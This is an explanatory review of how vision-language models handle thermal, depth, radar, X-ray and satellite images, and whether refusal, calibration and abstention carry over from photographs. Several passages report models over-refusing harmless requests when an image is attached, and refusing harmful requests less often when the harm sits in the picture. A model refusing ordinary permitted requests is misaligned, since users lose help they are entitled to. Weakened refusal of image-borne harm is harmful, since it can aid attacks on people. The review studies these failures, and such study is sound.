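# Whether the safety behaviour of vision-language models carries over to thermal, depth, radar, medical and satellite images

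## The models and the three safety behaviours in question

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can upload a picture of a street and ask how many cars are parked there. The picture is usually a photograph, or RGB image, which records visible light in red, green and blue channels. Users can also upload non-photographic sensor data, whose pixels record something other than visible colour. Examples include a thermal camera's record of heat, a depth sensor's map of distances, a radar image and an X-ray.

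Developers train these models to be safe as well as accurate. A safe model should refuse harmful requests, state a confidence that matches how often it is right, and decline to answer when the image lacks the information needed. Most of the training and testing for these behaviours uses text alone or text with photographs. The results may not carry over to images from other kinds of sensor, and for some combinations of behaviour and sensor there is very little evidence.

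### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers that summarises its content. Vo (2026) calls these lists visual tokens in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on VLMs. A projector, a small network, converts each list into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then uses the converted lists and the user's question to write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

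The language model can be far larger than the other parts. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined a 400-million-parameter encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only a 50-million-parameter projector between them. In their notation, the probability of an answer *a* is f(a | [Z; emb(q)]), where f is the language model, Z is the string of converted patches and emb(q) is the question in the same format. The square brackets join the two in that order, so f processes the image as if it were extra words in front of the question.

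The language model brings with it whatever refusal behaviour it learned in text training. No part of this chain checks what kind of image it receives. A false-colour thermal image, in which software assigns colours to temperatures, has red, green and blue channels like any photograph, and the encoder processes it in the same way.

Lee and colleagues also looked for where recognition happens in their model. They gave it a photograph of a dog on grass and estimated which word each image patch pointed to at each layer. The dog patches pointed to "dog" from layer 12 of 78. A simple classifier could separate object from background in the projector's output with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and all the layers of the language model together added at most 0.03. So the small vision side seems to supply the concepts, and the huge language model mostly puts them into words.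 If the same holds for thermal images, then when the encoder mistakes one object for another, the language model receives the wrong concept. This is a guess, though, based on one model and ordinary photographs.

Some models don't follow the three-part plan. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that most developers start with a pretrained encoder, while some newer ones train the encoder from scratch alongside the language model or leave it out. In their controlled comparison, the encoder trained from scratch did about as well as the pretrained ones. For this question, the design probably matters less than the choice of images.

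### Why photographs dominate the training

Developers turn to the web for the enormous numbers of images with text that they need. CLIP, the 2021 model whose recipe many encoders still follow, learned from 400 million image-text pairs. Its developers explain in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) that they used such pairs because large quantities are publicly available, whereas the carefully labelled collections of the time held around 100,000 photographs each. *LAION-5B* (2022) offered 5.8 billion pairs from crawled web pages. Brown and colleagues report that SigLIP 2, a commonly used encoder, processed 40 billion image-text samples in training.

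Most images people put on the web show what the eye can see. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a widely used open family of VLMs built on SigLIP 2, lists the things its developers collected pictures of: animals, plants, landmarks, food, and everyday objects such as vehicles, electronics and clothing. The 85 million training pairs for *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), another open model, came largely from web collections of the same kind.

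The web images used for training include many logos, charts and screenshots as well as photographs. The best public account of the mix is *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on a Swiss model whose developers publish all their training data. They ran an automatic classifier over about one per cent of six large image collections. Most of the collections were split roughly evenly between graphics and photographs, and the photographs most often showed objects, followed by people. The training lists also include medical and satellite images, but far fewer of them. One of the middle stages of training used 112,100 chest X-rays from a US government collection, compared with 153.3 million samples from a single web collection. No listed collection is devoted to thermal images.

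One problem is that little suitable data exists. According to *T-CLIP* (2026), researchers built the existing thermal datasets for detecting or outlining objects, so the images lack descriptions; one dataset gives every image the same caption, "An infrared thermal image". *Thermo-VL* (2026) describes the question-and-answer sets for paired thermal and ordinary images as small and meant mainly for evaluation. *DeepSight* (2026) reports a similar problem with depth and radar data. *Enhanced Vision-Language Models for Diverse Sensor Understanding* (2024) reports a typical result, in which models mistook heat patterns in a thermal image for reflected sunlight.

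### The three behaviours, on one thermal image

Suppose a thermal camera photographs the back of a house at night. The picture shows a parked car with a warm bonnet and, near the back door, a warm upright shape about the size of a child. The picture has no temperature scale.

Refusal means declining a request because fulfilling it would be harmful. For example, a model should decline when a user asks for the best way to break into the house in an image without alerting anyone. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, as when the owner asks where the house is losing heat and the model refuses because it treats the question as suspicious. A model's refusal threshold is how harmful a request must seem before the model refuses it. This threshold can be badly placed even if the model tells harmful from harmless requests quite well.

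Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, a model asked to identify a shape by a door might answer "a person, 70 per cent sure". If the model is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the answers it gives at 70 per cent confidence should be right. Checking this takes many answers, and expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy across them.

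Now the user asks what colour the car is. A thermal camera does not record paint colour, so the only good reply is that the image cannot settle the question. This reply is an abstention, which means declining to answer because the evidence is missing or insufficient. If the model also declines to say whether there is a car, that is a false abstention, because the image does contain that answer. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) counts any reply such as "Not visible" as an abstention, whether or not declining was right, so the abstention rate alone does not show how many abstentions were justified.

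These behaviours can fail separately because they depend on different things. The words of the break-in request are enough to justify refusing it, but the 70 per cent figure is only reliable if it matches the model's actual error rate on thermal pictures. If accuracy drops on such pictures and the stated confidence stays the same, calibration fails but refusal is unaffected. The same model could refuse the break-in request and then tell the owner, with 95 per cent confidence, that the fox by the back door is a child. Abstention can also fail because a language model can often produce a plausible answer from the question alone, such as "silver" for the colour of a car. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with pictures, Lee and colleagues' GLM-5.2 system got 42.3 per cent right with the images removed and 56.8 per cent with them.

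There is direct evidence that a model can abstain more often without seeing less. Gupta and Chakraborty took questions about ordinary pictures and added an instruction to abstain whenever the answer was uncertain or not visible. On one standard question set, the instruction raised the share of questions declined from zero to about 32 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B and about 13 per cent for LLaVA-v1.6. (The paper prints 0.32 and 0.13 under a percentage heading, but with 2,000 questions per set these can only be fractions.) Many of the declined questions had visible answers, which the models gave without the instruction. Corrupting the images still shifted the models' internal scores in the declined cases, so the images were still having an effect. When the researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with declining, the models gave the answers again.

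### Two expectations about refusal

Refusal should arguably carry over to images from any sensor, because the language model learned from text to refuse harmful text, and a request to plan a burglary contains the same words whatever picture comes with it. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) gives the best support for this view. It tested ten models with harmful images, blank images and no image, among other conditions. When the request was openly harmful, five of the ten refused more than 90 per cent of the time in every condition, and changing the image made little difference. Two models were exceptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7 per cent of harmful requests without an image and 76.9 per cent with a harmful one, while Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with any image than with none.

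The reason to expect the opposite is that general training covers a much wider range of inputs than safety training, so a model may be competent on inputs where nobody taught it to be careful. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) call this "mismatched generalization" in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. They argue that the examples that teach a model which answers people prefer cannot cover everything in its general training, and that its behaviour on the rest is unpredictable. *SafeCap* (2026) applies the point to vision-language models and says that text-only safety training does not cover the risks from images.

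The smaller version of Apertus 1.5 had 821.6 million image samples available across training, but Xu and colleagues state that the preference stages, which come last, "use no multimodal inputs". This is a reason to expect weaker safety behaviour on images, but it doesn't prove it, because earlier stages can also shape refusals. If a model gets this little safety training on photographs, it is hard to see where it would have learned caution about thermal images.

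Results on ordinary pictures count against the claim that only the text matters. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to harmless and harmful requests that never mentioned a picture. The refusal threshold clearly moved in 17 of 22 model settings, becoming stricter in ten and more lenient in seven. With the image, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 74.1 per cent of the harmless requests, up from 40.0 per cent, and one version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 29.3 per cent of the harmful ones, down from 61.8 per cent. A photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank image, which suggests that the effect comes mostly from the presence of an image and little from its content. If so, a thermal image might shift refusal about as much as an ordinary photograph does, but the study included no sensor images.

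*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) suggests the opposite about content. The study varied the emotional tone of the image and the text separately, and safety scores changed much more with the image's tone. Harmless-looking pictures weakened the reaction to risky language. The scores measure safety for a particular user's circumstances, which differs somewhat from refusing harmful requests, so the two findings may not conflict.

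Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether the harm is clear from the request alone or depends on the image. "Help me break into this house" is harmful on its face, while "When should I go in by the back door?" is harmful only in context, some of which the model has to get from the picture. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* found that nine of the ten models refused less than 26 per cent of the time when harmful images came with harmless-sounding requests. Refusals were more common, at 10 to 60 per cent, when the image contained harmful writing, because the models could turn the writing back into text. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports, however, that added safety guidance works less well when a harmful instruction is in an image than when a user types it. A thermal image of a back garden contains no writing for the model to turn into text. The natural guess is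 that refusal carries over to a new sensor when the words alone reveal the harm, and weakens when the model must recognise the danger in the image.

Calibration and abstention depend on what the image can support, so the wording of the request does not protect them in the same way. Researchers have measured confidence on medical images in some depth but have studied abstention less consistently. There is little evidence on refusal because most tests use photographs, blank images or pictures of text.

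### A new sensor, a bad photograph and an unusual viewpoint

The subject here is sensor shift, a change from the kind of image a model was trained on to one made by a different sensor. Papers on "robustness" often group it with other ways an image can be unfamiliar. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalize LMMs to Versatile Visual Modalities via Fabricated Modality Synthesis*, describe a thermal image and a photograph as two samplings of the same physical scene. Both show the same person and car, but the pixels have different meanings, and orange in the thermal image may stand for a temperature. Someone who has never seen a thermal image can still pick out the car without knowing what the orange means, and Yuan and colleagues treat perceiving the scene and understanding the sensor as separate abilities. A model may have only one of them. *ThermEval* (2026), a set of tests on thermal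 images, found that most VLMs could tell a thermal image from a photograph but did far worse when they had to reason about temperature.

Fog, noise and bad exposure differ from a change of sensor. A foggy photograph has lost information, but its colours still represent the colours of the scene. VLMs can be fairly tolerant of this kind of degradation. Lee and colleagues tested a version of their system built on GLM-5.3 on MMMU-Pro images with altered noise, brightness and saturation. Moderate changes caused no clear overall loss, but very heavy noise lowered accuracy by 21.42 percentage points and a twelvefold increase in brightness lowered it by 17.48. We can infer little about sensor shift from these results. A thermal image can be perfectly sharp, so a model that has learned to be less confident about murky pictures may not become less confident about it.

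Optical satellite images record visible light, as ordinary photographs do, but the camera looks straight down, so they show roofs where a street photograph shows walls and doors. A model that fails on them may have seen too few pictures from above; such images make up a small share of the Apertus training data. Satellites also take radar images, which differ from ordinary photographs in both viewpoint and sensor. A score on "satellite images" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which instrument took them.

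## How sensor readings reach the model

A VLM accepts pictures, so developers have to convert a sensor's readings into a form it can process. The simplest method is to draw the readings as a picture. Developers can also use a second AI model to turn the readings into a synthetic photograph, or add components to the VLM for the new sensor. All of these methods can lose information, and some add details that the sensor never recorded.

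### What each pixel records

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation and calculates temperature from it. The camera maker FLIR explains in a manual that the radiation also depends on the surface's emissivity (how readily it gives off heat), on reflections from the surroundings and on the air in between. IRED's *What is emissivity?* illustrates the effect of emissivity with a metal cube whose sides are equally hot. The shiny side looks darker than a piece of electrical tape stuck to it. So a dark patch in a thermal image may be cold, or it may be hot polished metal. Thermal images also lack paint colour and most lettering.

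In a depth image, each pixel records the distance to whatever is in front of the sensor. The image shows shapes well but has no colour or print, so a poster of a person appears as a flat rectangle. An X-ray pixel records how much of the beam got through the body, and everything along the beam's path overlaps in the image. Computed tomography (CT) combines many X-ray measurements into slices. Its values are in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is -1,000.

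Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces images from aircraft or satellites, even at night or through cloud. The instrument sends out pulses and records how much energy comes back, as NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* explains. According to NASA's advice on reading radar images, calm water looks black because it reflects the pulse away from the instrument, while rough ground looks bright. The tops of tall objects can appear shifted onto their neighbours. SAR images also have a grainy pattern called speckle because each pixel mixes echoes from many objects too small to tell apart.

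Multispectral cameras record visible light and several bands beyond it. The European Sentinel-2 satellites record 13 bands, of which NASA lists four at a resolution of 10 metres, six at 20 and three at 60. These images contain more colour information than a photograph but much less detail, because even the smallest pixels cover an area larger than a car.

### Drawing the readings as a picture

Image encoders usually expect three colour channels with 256 levels each. Thermal and depth sensors often record 14 or 16 bits per pixel, which allows 16,384 or 65,536 levels, so converting their readings to an ordinary image merges many of these levels.

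For thermal images, the usual starting point is to choose a minimum and a maximum temperature and spread the grey levels evenly between them. *Spatio-temporal Characterization of Thermal Fluctuations in a Non-turbulent Rayleigh-Bénard Convection* (2019), a study of heated fluids, gives the formula for going back from a grey level *g* to a temperature:

T = T_min + (g / 255) × (T_max − T_min)

With a range of -20 to 120 °C, each grey level covers about 0.55 °C, and level 128 means about 50 °C. The camera in the fluid study can detect differences of less than 0.045 °C, so about twelve distinguishable temperatures would share one grey level. If the camera rescales to a range of 20 to 40 °C, level 128 means about 30 °C. The two images could be identical even though the temperatures differ by about 20 °C wherever the grey level is 128.

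Thermal cameras often rescale their readings automatically. *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras* (2020) notes that a spot giving off constant heat may change brightness from one frame to the next. *Smoothness-based Edge Detection using Low-SNR Camera for Robot Navigation* (2017) describes a camera whose raw images have a fixed step of 0.01 °C per level, and warns that many conversions to 8 bits change that step with every frame. It suggests scaling every frame by the same factor and cutting off values outside the 256 levels.

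Other conversions clip the coldest and hottest one per cent of pixels, which could make a small flame hard to distinguish from its surroundings. Some boost contrast unevenly across the picture, and *Thermal Chameleon* (2024) reports that these tend to weaken local detail in some regions and amplify noise. *A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022) describes most such enhancement as irreversible. False colour adds no information to the measurement. A model may still recognise a thermal image when the colours change, but it needs the scale to turn a colour into a temperature. If the homeowner in the earlier example asks whether the shape by the door is at body temperature, and the picture has no scale, the model should abstain.

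Depth images have the same problem. Dividing ten metres of depth into 256 levels makes each level about 39 mm, so a cable on the floor can become indistinguishable from the floor. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), a recipe for training models to produce depth maps as pictures, scales each map by its own nearest and farthest points. That discards the real distances, so a dolls' house and a real house could look alike. *SpatialBot* (2024) avoids most of the loss by splitting the distance across the three colour channels. One records steps of 1 mm, another steps of 32 mm and the third steps of 1,024 mm, which together cover distances up to 131 metres. A model then has to learn how the colours encode distance.

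CT has a more settled practice, because radiologists already choose a "window" of values to display. The right window depends on what they are looking for. *RIQE* (2026), a method for judging CT image quality, warns that a window set for soft tissue would destroy the detail in the lungs. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on Google's open medical VLM, describes putting a different window in each colour channel: red covers -1,024 to 1,024 Hounsfield units (HU), green covers -135 to 215 for soft tissue, and blue covers 0 to 80 for the brain and fresh bleeding. One brightness level therefore spans about 8 HU in red and only 0.3 in blue. For magnetic resonance (MR) scans, whose values are only relative, the developers scaled each scan by its own minimum and maximum and copied the result into all three channels.

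The choice of rendering does not always matter much. *XGLASS* (2026) tests a way of selecting useful CT slices. It showed the slices to two medical VLMs, both as three-window colour images and as plain grey ones, and the selection method helped in both cases. The researchers sorted the models' replies into yes, no and unknown, and none were unknown. The study did not test abstention, though, so it does not show whether the models should have declined any questions.

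### Explaining the picture to Gemini 2.5

A developer can also tell the model what the colours mean. Google researchers tried this, without further training, on Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose VLM that they describe as trained only on RGB images. *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* (Mallya, Gigi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *Unlocking Multi-Spectral Data for Multi-Modal Models* (Kim, Mallya and Angelova, 2026) extended it.

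Gemini received each Sentinel-2 scene as six pictures. The first was an ordinary colour image. The second showed near-infrared light as red, red as green and green as blue. The other four were maps of calculated indices, one for vegetation, one for water and two for moisture. The standard vegetation index is (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red), which is high for healthy leaves because they reflect near-infrared light and absorb red. The prompt listed the satellite's bands, their resolutions and the bands used in each picture. It also described the colour scales and noted that the moisture maps help to identify wet and dry areas. Gemini then chose from a list of land types.

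The researchers used two standard sets of satellite images. EuroSat has one correct label per image and is scored by accuracy. BigEarthNet images can have several labels, so it is scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the correct labels and gives fewer wrong ones.

| What Gemini 2.5 received | BigEarthNet (F1, 19 land types) | EuroSat (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
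| Colour image only | 0.414 | 66.3% |
| Six pictures with explanations | 0.453 | 69.1% |
| The same, with descriptions of the land types | 0.507 | 70.7% |
| Six pictures with explanations and step-by-step checking | 0.523 | 72.7% |

In step-by-step checking, the model proposes a few land types, looks for evidence of each in the images and then decides. The extra images seem to correct some mistakes. In one example, Gemini mistook a bluish-green forest for a sea or lake when it had only the colour image, but identified it correctly when it had all six images.

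However, the largest gains in the table come from tests that changed the instructions as well as the pictures. Kim and colleagues tested the two changes separately on a smaller part of BigEarthNet. With the basic prompt, the extra pictures raised F1 from 0.410 to 0.479. With step-by-step checking, the colour image alone scored 0.529 and all six pictures scored 0.534, which is barely higher. That six-picture score fell to 0.518 when the researchers removed the text explaining how they had made the pictures. So step-by-step checking with the colour image alone gave most of the improvement from 0.410 to 0.534, without any data from outside the visible range. The paper does not report this comparison for EuroSat.

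Neither paper tested refusal, calibration or abstention. The printed prompts told the model to output only option numbers, and the options did not include "cannot tell". Mallya and colleagues suggest the method would also suit radar, depth and heat sensors, but leave that for future work.

### Translating the readings into a photograph

A developer can use a generative model to translate a sensor image into one that looks like a photograph, instead of explaining the unfamiliar colours. This may help a VLM that has seen few infrared images, and it has raised scores on IF-Bench, a set of questions about infrared images. But the generative model has to fill in whatever the sensor did not record.

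Sarkar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAR-TopoGuard* why radar images are hard to translate into optical ones. Many different optical scenes fit the same radar reading, so a translator trained to produce plausible pictures adds field patterns, road-like strokes or water texture that the radar data does not support. It can also remove or move real structures. The researchers tested three translators they trained themselves and two versions of a ready-made one, using radar and optical images from the Sentinel satellites.

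The translations were poor. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how closely two pictures match, was about 9 to 13 decibels, which means a typical pixel error of roughly 22 to 35 per cent of the full brightness range. With the translator Pix2Pix, only about 27 per cent of the edge pixels in the main test, and 13 per cent in a separate winter set, lined up with edges in the real optical image. Sarkar and colleagues say that these are not the best translators available, so newer ones may do better.

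Their remedy generates five candidate pictures, picks the one whose edges best match the radar, and smooths away fine detail where the radar shows no edge. It helped only slightly. For Pix2Pix, the share of edge pixels that were correct rose by less than 0.2 percentage points, and the smoothing removed some faint true edges.

Invented detail can be hard to notice because a common score, the Fréchet Inception Distance, does not measure it. *GeoSET* (2026), on another radar translator, explains that the score compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, not whether each output matches its radar input. A realistic road in the wrong place therefore need not hurt the score. *OSCAR* (2026) attributes many of these errors to speckle and geometric distortion, and guides its own translator with text prompts naming the kinds of land in the scene. The prompts may well help, but if one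 names the wrong kind of land, the translator could draw it convincingly.

Translation seems the riskiest of the three methods for calibration and abstention. A translated picture looks like the ordinary photographs the model was mostly trained on, and nothing marks which details are guesses. A false-colour picture looks unusual, which might make a model less confident or more likely to abstain. This is an inference, because Sarkar and colleagues measured the quality of the translated pictures but did not give them to a VLM.

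### Adding components for the new sensor

Developers can avoid translation by giving the sensor its own path into the VLM. *Thermo-VL* does this for pairs of thermal images and photographs that line up pixel by pixel. It starts from Molmo-7B, an open VLM, and keeps the original image encoder and language model frozen (unchanged by training). A second encoder processes the thermal image. The researchers first trained this encoder to reconstruct infrared images after hiding 75 per cent of the patches.

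A fusion module then combines the two images. It compares each thermal patch with the user's question and with the photograph, and calculates a correction to the matching photograph patch:

R† = R + α × ΔR

Here R is the list of numbers for the photograph patch, ΔR is the correction from the thermal image, and α is a "gate" between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the correction to use. If α is close to 0, the thermal image has almost no effect on that patch. During training, the researchers hid a tenth of each photograph so that the model could not rely on the photograph alone.

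The training set has 19,500 image pairs and about 54,000 questions with answers. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote many of the questions and answers. Another model generated some of the thermal images from ordinary photographs, so part of the heat data used in training is estimated rather than measured.

The researchers tested the model on about 15,000 yes-or-no questions, which another OpenAI model wrote and people screened. On questions with both images, accuracy rose from 75.8 per cent for the original Molmo to 89.0 per cent. It stayed at 88.7 per cent on questions with only a photograph and rose one point, to 82.2 per cent, on questions with only a thermal image. Qwen2.5-VL, which had no special training for the task, scored 86.3 per cent on the thermal-only questions. The benefit therefore comes mostly from combining the two images. The fusion design accounts for part of it, since accuracy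 with both images fell to 82.3 per cent when the researchers removed the link to the user's question.

*DUALVISION* (Majeedi, Ruan and colleagues) uses a simpler design built on LLaVA-1.5. One frozen encoder, trained on ordinary web images, processes both the photograph and the infrared image. Each photograph patch then draws information from infrared patches near the same position, within a radius of one patch, then two, then three. The language model receives a single fused set of patches, so the main processing needs about a quarter of the computation that two full sets would. Unlike Thermo-VL, DualVision also trains small additions to the language model. This could affect its refusals, since further training can weaken safety behaviour.

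DualVision's training data has about 25,000 image pairs and 204,000 questions with answers. An Anthropic language model proposed captions for the infrared images, a second model scored how well each caption matched the image, and the language model revised them over nine rounds. One published caption gives "strong bicycle-related scores" as part of the reason the scene is probably a street, which is a guess from the scoring model's output. Another copy of the language model compared about 1,700 captions with descriptions of the matching photographs and rated 86.7 per cent good or very good for accuracy. The rest may have taught DualVision things that were not in the images.

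The test set has 500 yes-or-no questions, each about a different image pair. The researchers blurred, darkened or added fog to the photographs and left the infrared images unchanged. With clear photographs, DualVision got 88.4 per cent right, slightly less than the 90.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL without DualVision's training. Under the heaviest blur, DualVision still got 82.6 per cent, while Qwen2.5-VL fell to 60.6 per cent. Much of this robustness comes from the training data, which included degraded photographs, since LLaVA-1.5 with the same training but no special fusion got 80.3 per cent under the same blur. The test somewhat overstates the robustness, because real fog can affect an infrared camera too.

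Sensor readings that enter the model by a separate path still lose information when they are drawn as a picture. Thermo-VL, for example, copies the single thermal channel into three and then applies Molmo's ordinary image processing. The extra input can also come from another model instead of a sensor. *SD-VLM* (2025) adds a code for distance to each image patch, and when no depth map is available it uses one that another model has estimated, so its answers about distance may not rest on measurements.

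The tests of Thermo-VL and DualVision measured only accuracy, not refusal, calibration or abstention. Thermo-VL came closest, because the instructions for writing its training questions called for some that the images could not answer, with replies saying so, but its test questions all had to be answerable with yes or no. DualVision's test includes questions such as whether the wheelie bins are green, even when the photograph is badly degraded. The infrared image cannot show colour, so declining to answer may be right for some of the worst photographs, but the test would count it as wrong.

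## What models get right and wrong in thermal, depth and radar images

Current VLMs can usually recognise that a thermal image is thermal, and can name the scene and the larger objects in it. They do worse at counting, locating small objects and detecting false sensor readings. Some failures that researchers first described as general now mostly affect small or old models, so it matters which model each result comes from.

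The first tests were narrow. SPARK (2024) covered thermal, depth and X-ray images, and RGB-Th-Bench paired thermal images with ordinary photographs. *ThermEval* notes that RGB-Th-Bench has only yes-or-no questions and does not test whether a model can interpret temperatures.

### Temperatures and people in thermal images

*ThermEval*, published in February 2026, tested 25 models on about 55,000 questions. Its seven tasks range from telling a thermal image from a photograph to estimating the temperature of someone's forehead. Its street scenes come from two public collections, FLIR and LLVIP. For the temperature questions, the researchers photographed 35 adults around their institute with a camera that records a temperature for every pixel. They added a colour bar to the images, a scale that links colours to temperatures.

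Most recent models could tell thermal images from photographs more than 95 per cent of the time. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, scored 0.68 on the FLIR images and 0.44 in a second test, where the thermal images came in five palettes. The change of colours does not explain the whole drop, because the first test mixed thermal images with photographs and the second had only thermal images. But colour strongly affected LLaVA-1.5's results in the second test, and some false colours helped. It recognised 23 per cent of the images in plain grey, 13 per cent in a palette called "spring" and 98 per cent in one called "magma". InternVL3-38B, a larger and newer open model, recognised nearly every image in all five palettes.

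Counting people was harder. On the FLIR street scenes, Llama 3.2 was the best general VLM without thermal training, and its counts were off by 2.84 people on average. Human annotators were off by 1.73, so the images are hard for people too, especially when warm bodies overlap. On LLVIP, the average error was 0.48 for the best model and 0.30 for humans. Nearly all the models' errors on FLIR were undercounts. InternVL3-38B, for example, had an average error of 2.93, and its counts were on average 2.91 too low. Undercounts are the worse error for a search team, which would rather check an empty warm patch than miss someone. The researchers did not report counting results for Google's Gemini models, so newer models may do better.

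The researchers did test Gemini 3 Pro on the temperature tasks. The table compares its results with those of people and of the best open general or chart-reading model on each task. The table excludes a model that the researchers trained on thermal images.

| Task | Best open model | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two people has the warmer forehead, nose or chest (accuracy; guessing gives 0.50) | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
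| Rank one person's forehead, nose and chest by temperature (accuracy; guessing gives 0.17) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Read the temperature at a marked point (average error) | 2.88 °C | 1.86 °C | 2.73 °C |
| Estimate the temperature of a body part (average error) | 1.51 °C | 1.47 °C | 2.04 °C |
| Estimate it from 10 feet away (average error) | 0.76 °C | 0.90 °C | 1.22 °C |

The paper's summary says that models "consistently fail at temperature-grounded reasoning". That fits many of the open models, but Gemini 3 Pro beat humans on every task in the table except comparing two people. That task had only 155 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro trailed humans by about 15 answers. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, also beat humans at reading the temperature at a marked point, with an average error of 2.04 °C. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro did not, with an average error of 3.26 °C.

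Temperature estimates at the marked points are better evidence that a model can read the image than estimates for body parts, because the researchers placed the points at random. Skin temperatures vary less, so a sensible guess can score well. ChartGemma, a small model built for reading charts, never identified the thermal images as thermal in the FLIR palette test. Yet at a distance of two feet, its estimates of body-part temperatures had an average error of 1.20 °C, compared with 1.23 °C for humans. This slightly lower error probably doesn't mean that ChartGemma understands thermal images better than people do.

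Two open models, MiniCPM-V 2.6 and InternVL3-8B, sometimes answered 37 °C for a body part regardless of what the image showed. This looks like a language prior, an expectation based only on the words of the question. The researchers tested this more directly with Qwen2.5-VL by raising or lowering the temperatures of the forehead, chest and nose by up to three degrees and leaving everything else unchanged. If a model read the image, its answers would follow the change and its error would stay about the same. Qwen2.5-VL's answers were too high and only partly followed the image, with an average error of 1.86 °C when the temperatures were raised by three degrees and 5.15 °C when they were lowered by three.

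Explaining thermal imaging in the prompt did little to improve temperature readings and sometimes made them worse. The 14-billion-parameter InternVL's error at two feet, for example, rose from 1.01 to 2.04 °C. Fine-tuning, or further training on specialised data, helped much more. It cut Qwen2.5-VL's average error at marked points from 2.88 to 1.55 °C, a lower error than Gemini 3 Pro's. But the fine-tuned model still got only 58 per cent of the two-person comparisons right, not far above guessing, which suggests that reading a colour off a scale is easier to teach than comparing two people.

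A model that beats people at reading temperatures from thermal images could still sort healthy and feverish people badly. *ThermEval* describes errors of one to two degrees as unacceptable for fever screening, and even the camera it used is accurate only to within a degree.

### Infrared scenes, and turning them into photographs

*IF-Bench* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 models on aspects of thermal images other than temperature, such as what kind of place an image shows, where the camera was and what an animal is doing. The test has 680 multiple-choice questions about 499 images from 23 infrared datasets. The researchers asked each question eight times, in English and Chinese and with the options in four different orders, so that a model could not score well by favouring option A.

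ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Vision-1.6 scored highest, at 84.2 per cent, and the open InternVL3.5-241B scored 83.9. Most models could identify the type of scene, often scoring above 90 per cent. Models did worst on counting and spatial relations, where average scores were below 60 per cent and even the best models scored only around 70. The counting results agree with the street-scene counts in *ThermEval*, although the two tests use different images and mostly different models.

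Letting the models reason at length before answering raised their scores on understanding heat patterns by 4.2 points but lowered their scores on locating objects by 4.9. The average gain was only 0.34 points. Perhaps longer reasoning helps a model work out what a warm patch means but doesn't help it locate an object it has perceived badly.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the translation method from the previous section in which the VLM receives both the infrared image and the synthetic photograph. To produce the photographs, they fine-tuned an open image-editing model on 50,000 pairs of photographs and thermal images. The method raised the overall scores of eight VLMs by 0.7 to 4.8 points. The largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B, gained the least, perhaps because it needs less help with unfamiliar pictures.

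The results for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the gain comes from, and what the synthetic photograph loses.

| What Qwen2.5-VL-7B received | All questions | Understanding heat patterns | Counting | Recognising actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared image | 71.1% | 58.9% | 42.7% | 74.0% |
| Synthetic photograph only | 69.2% | 50.0% | 46.1% | 80.8% |
| Both pictures | 73.2% | 55.0% | 49.3% | 80.4% |
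| Both, with a short note on infrared images | 74.2% | 60.4% | 48.3% | 80.4% |

The synthetic photograph makes people and their movements easier to recognise, but it contains no heat measurements. Adding it to the infrared image lowered the score on heat-pattern questions until the researchers also added an explanation of what infrared images show. Even with this explanation, three of the eight models did worse on those questions using the full method than using the infrared image alone, although their overall scores rose. InternVL3.5-4B's score on heat patterns fell from 58.4 to 49.8 per cent. A developer who looked only at the overall score could adopt the method and make a heat-inspection tool worse.

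IF-Bench can't show whether a model abstains when it should. A VLM drafted most of the questions, and human checkers then removed those that couldn't be answered from the image.

### Correct answers with poor explanations

A multiple-choice score also doesn't show how a model reached its answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Heat*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the same infrared questions to 11 general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked them to explain their answers. An explanation passed only if it pointed to specific evidence in the image and avoided visible-light cues such as colour. For questions about heat, it also had to use valid heat evidence.

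On average, 36.9 per cent of the correct answers came with an explanation that failed. In some cases, a model chose the right option but justified it with headlight reflections. The failure rate was about 4 to 18 per cent for the strongest models and 47 to 88 per cent for the weakest. Six of the 11 models have seven billion parameters or fewer, which raises the average. The finding therefore gives much more reason for caution about small models that might run on a camera or a drone than about the leading models.

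Explanations failed most often on questions where heat matters least. Nearly half of the correct answers about the type of scene came with explanations that failed, compared with 13 per cent of those about heat patterns. A model can identify a road from its outline, so a poor explanation for such an answer may do little harm.

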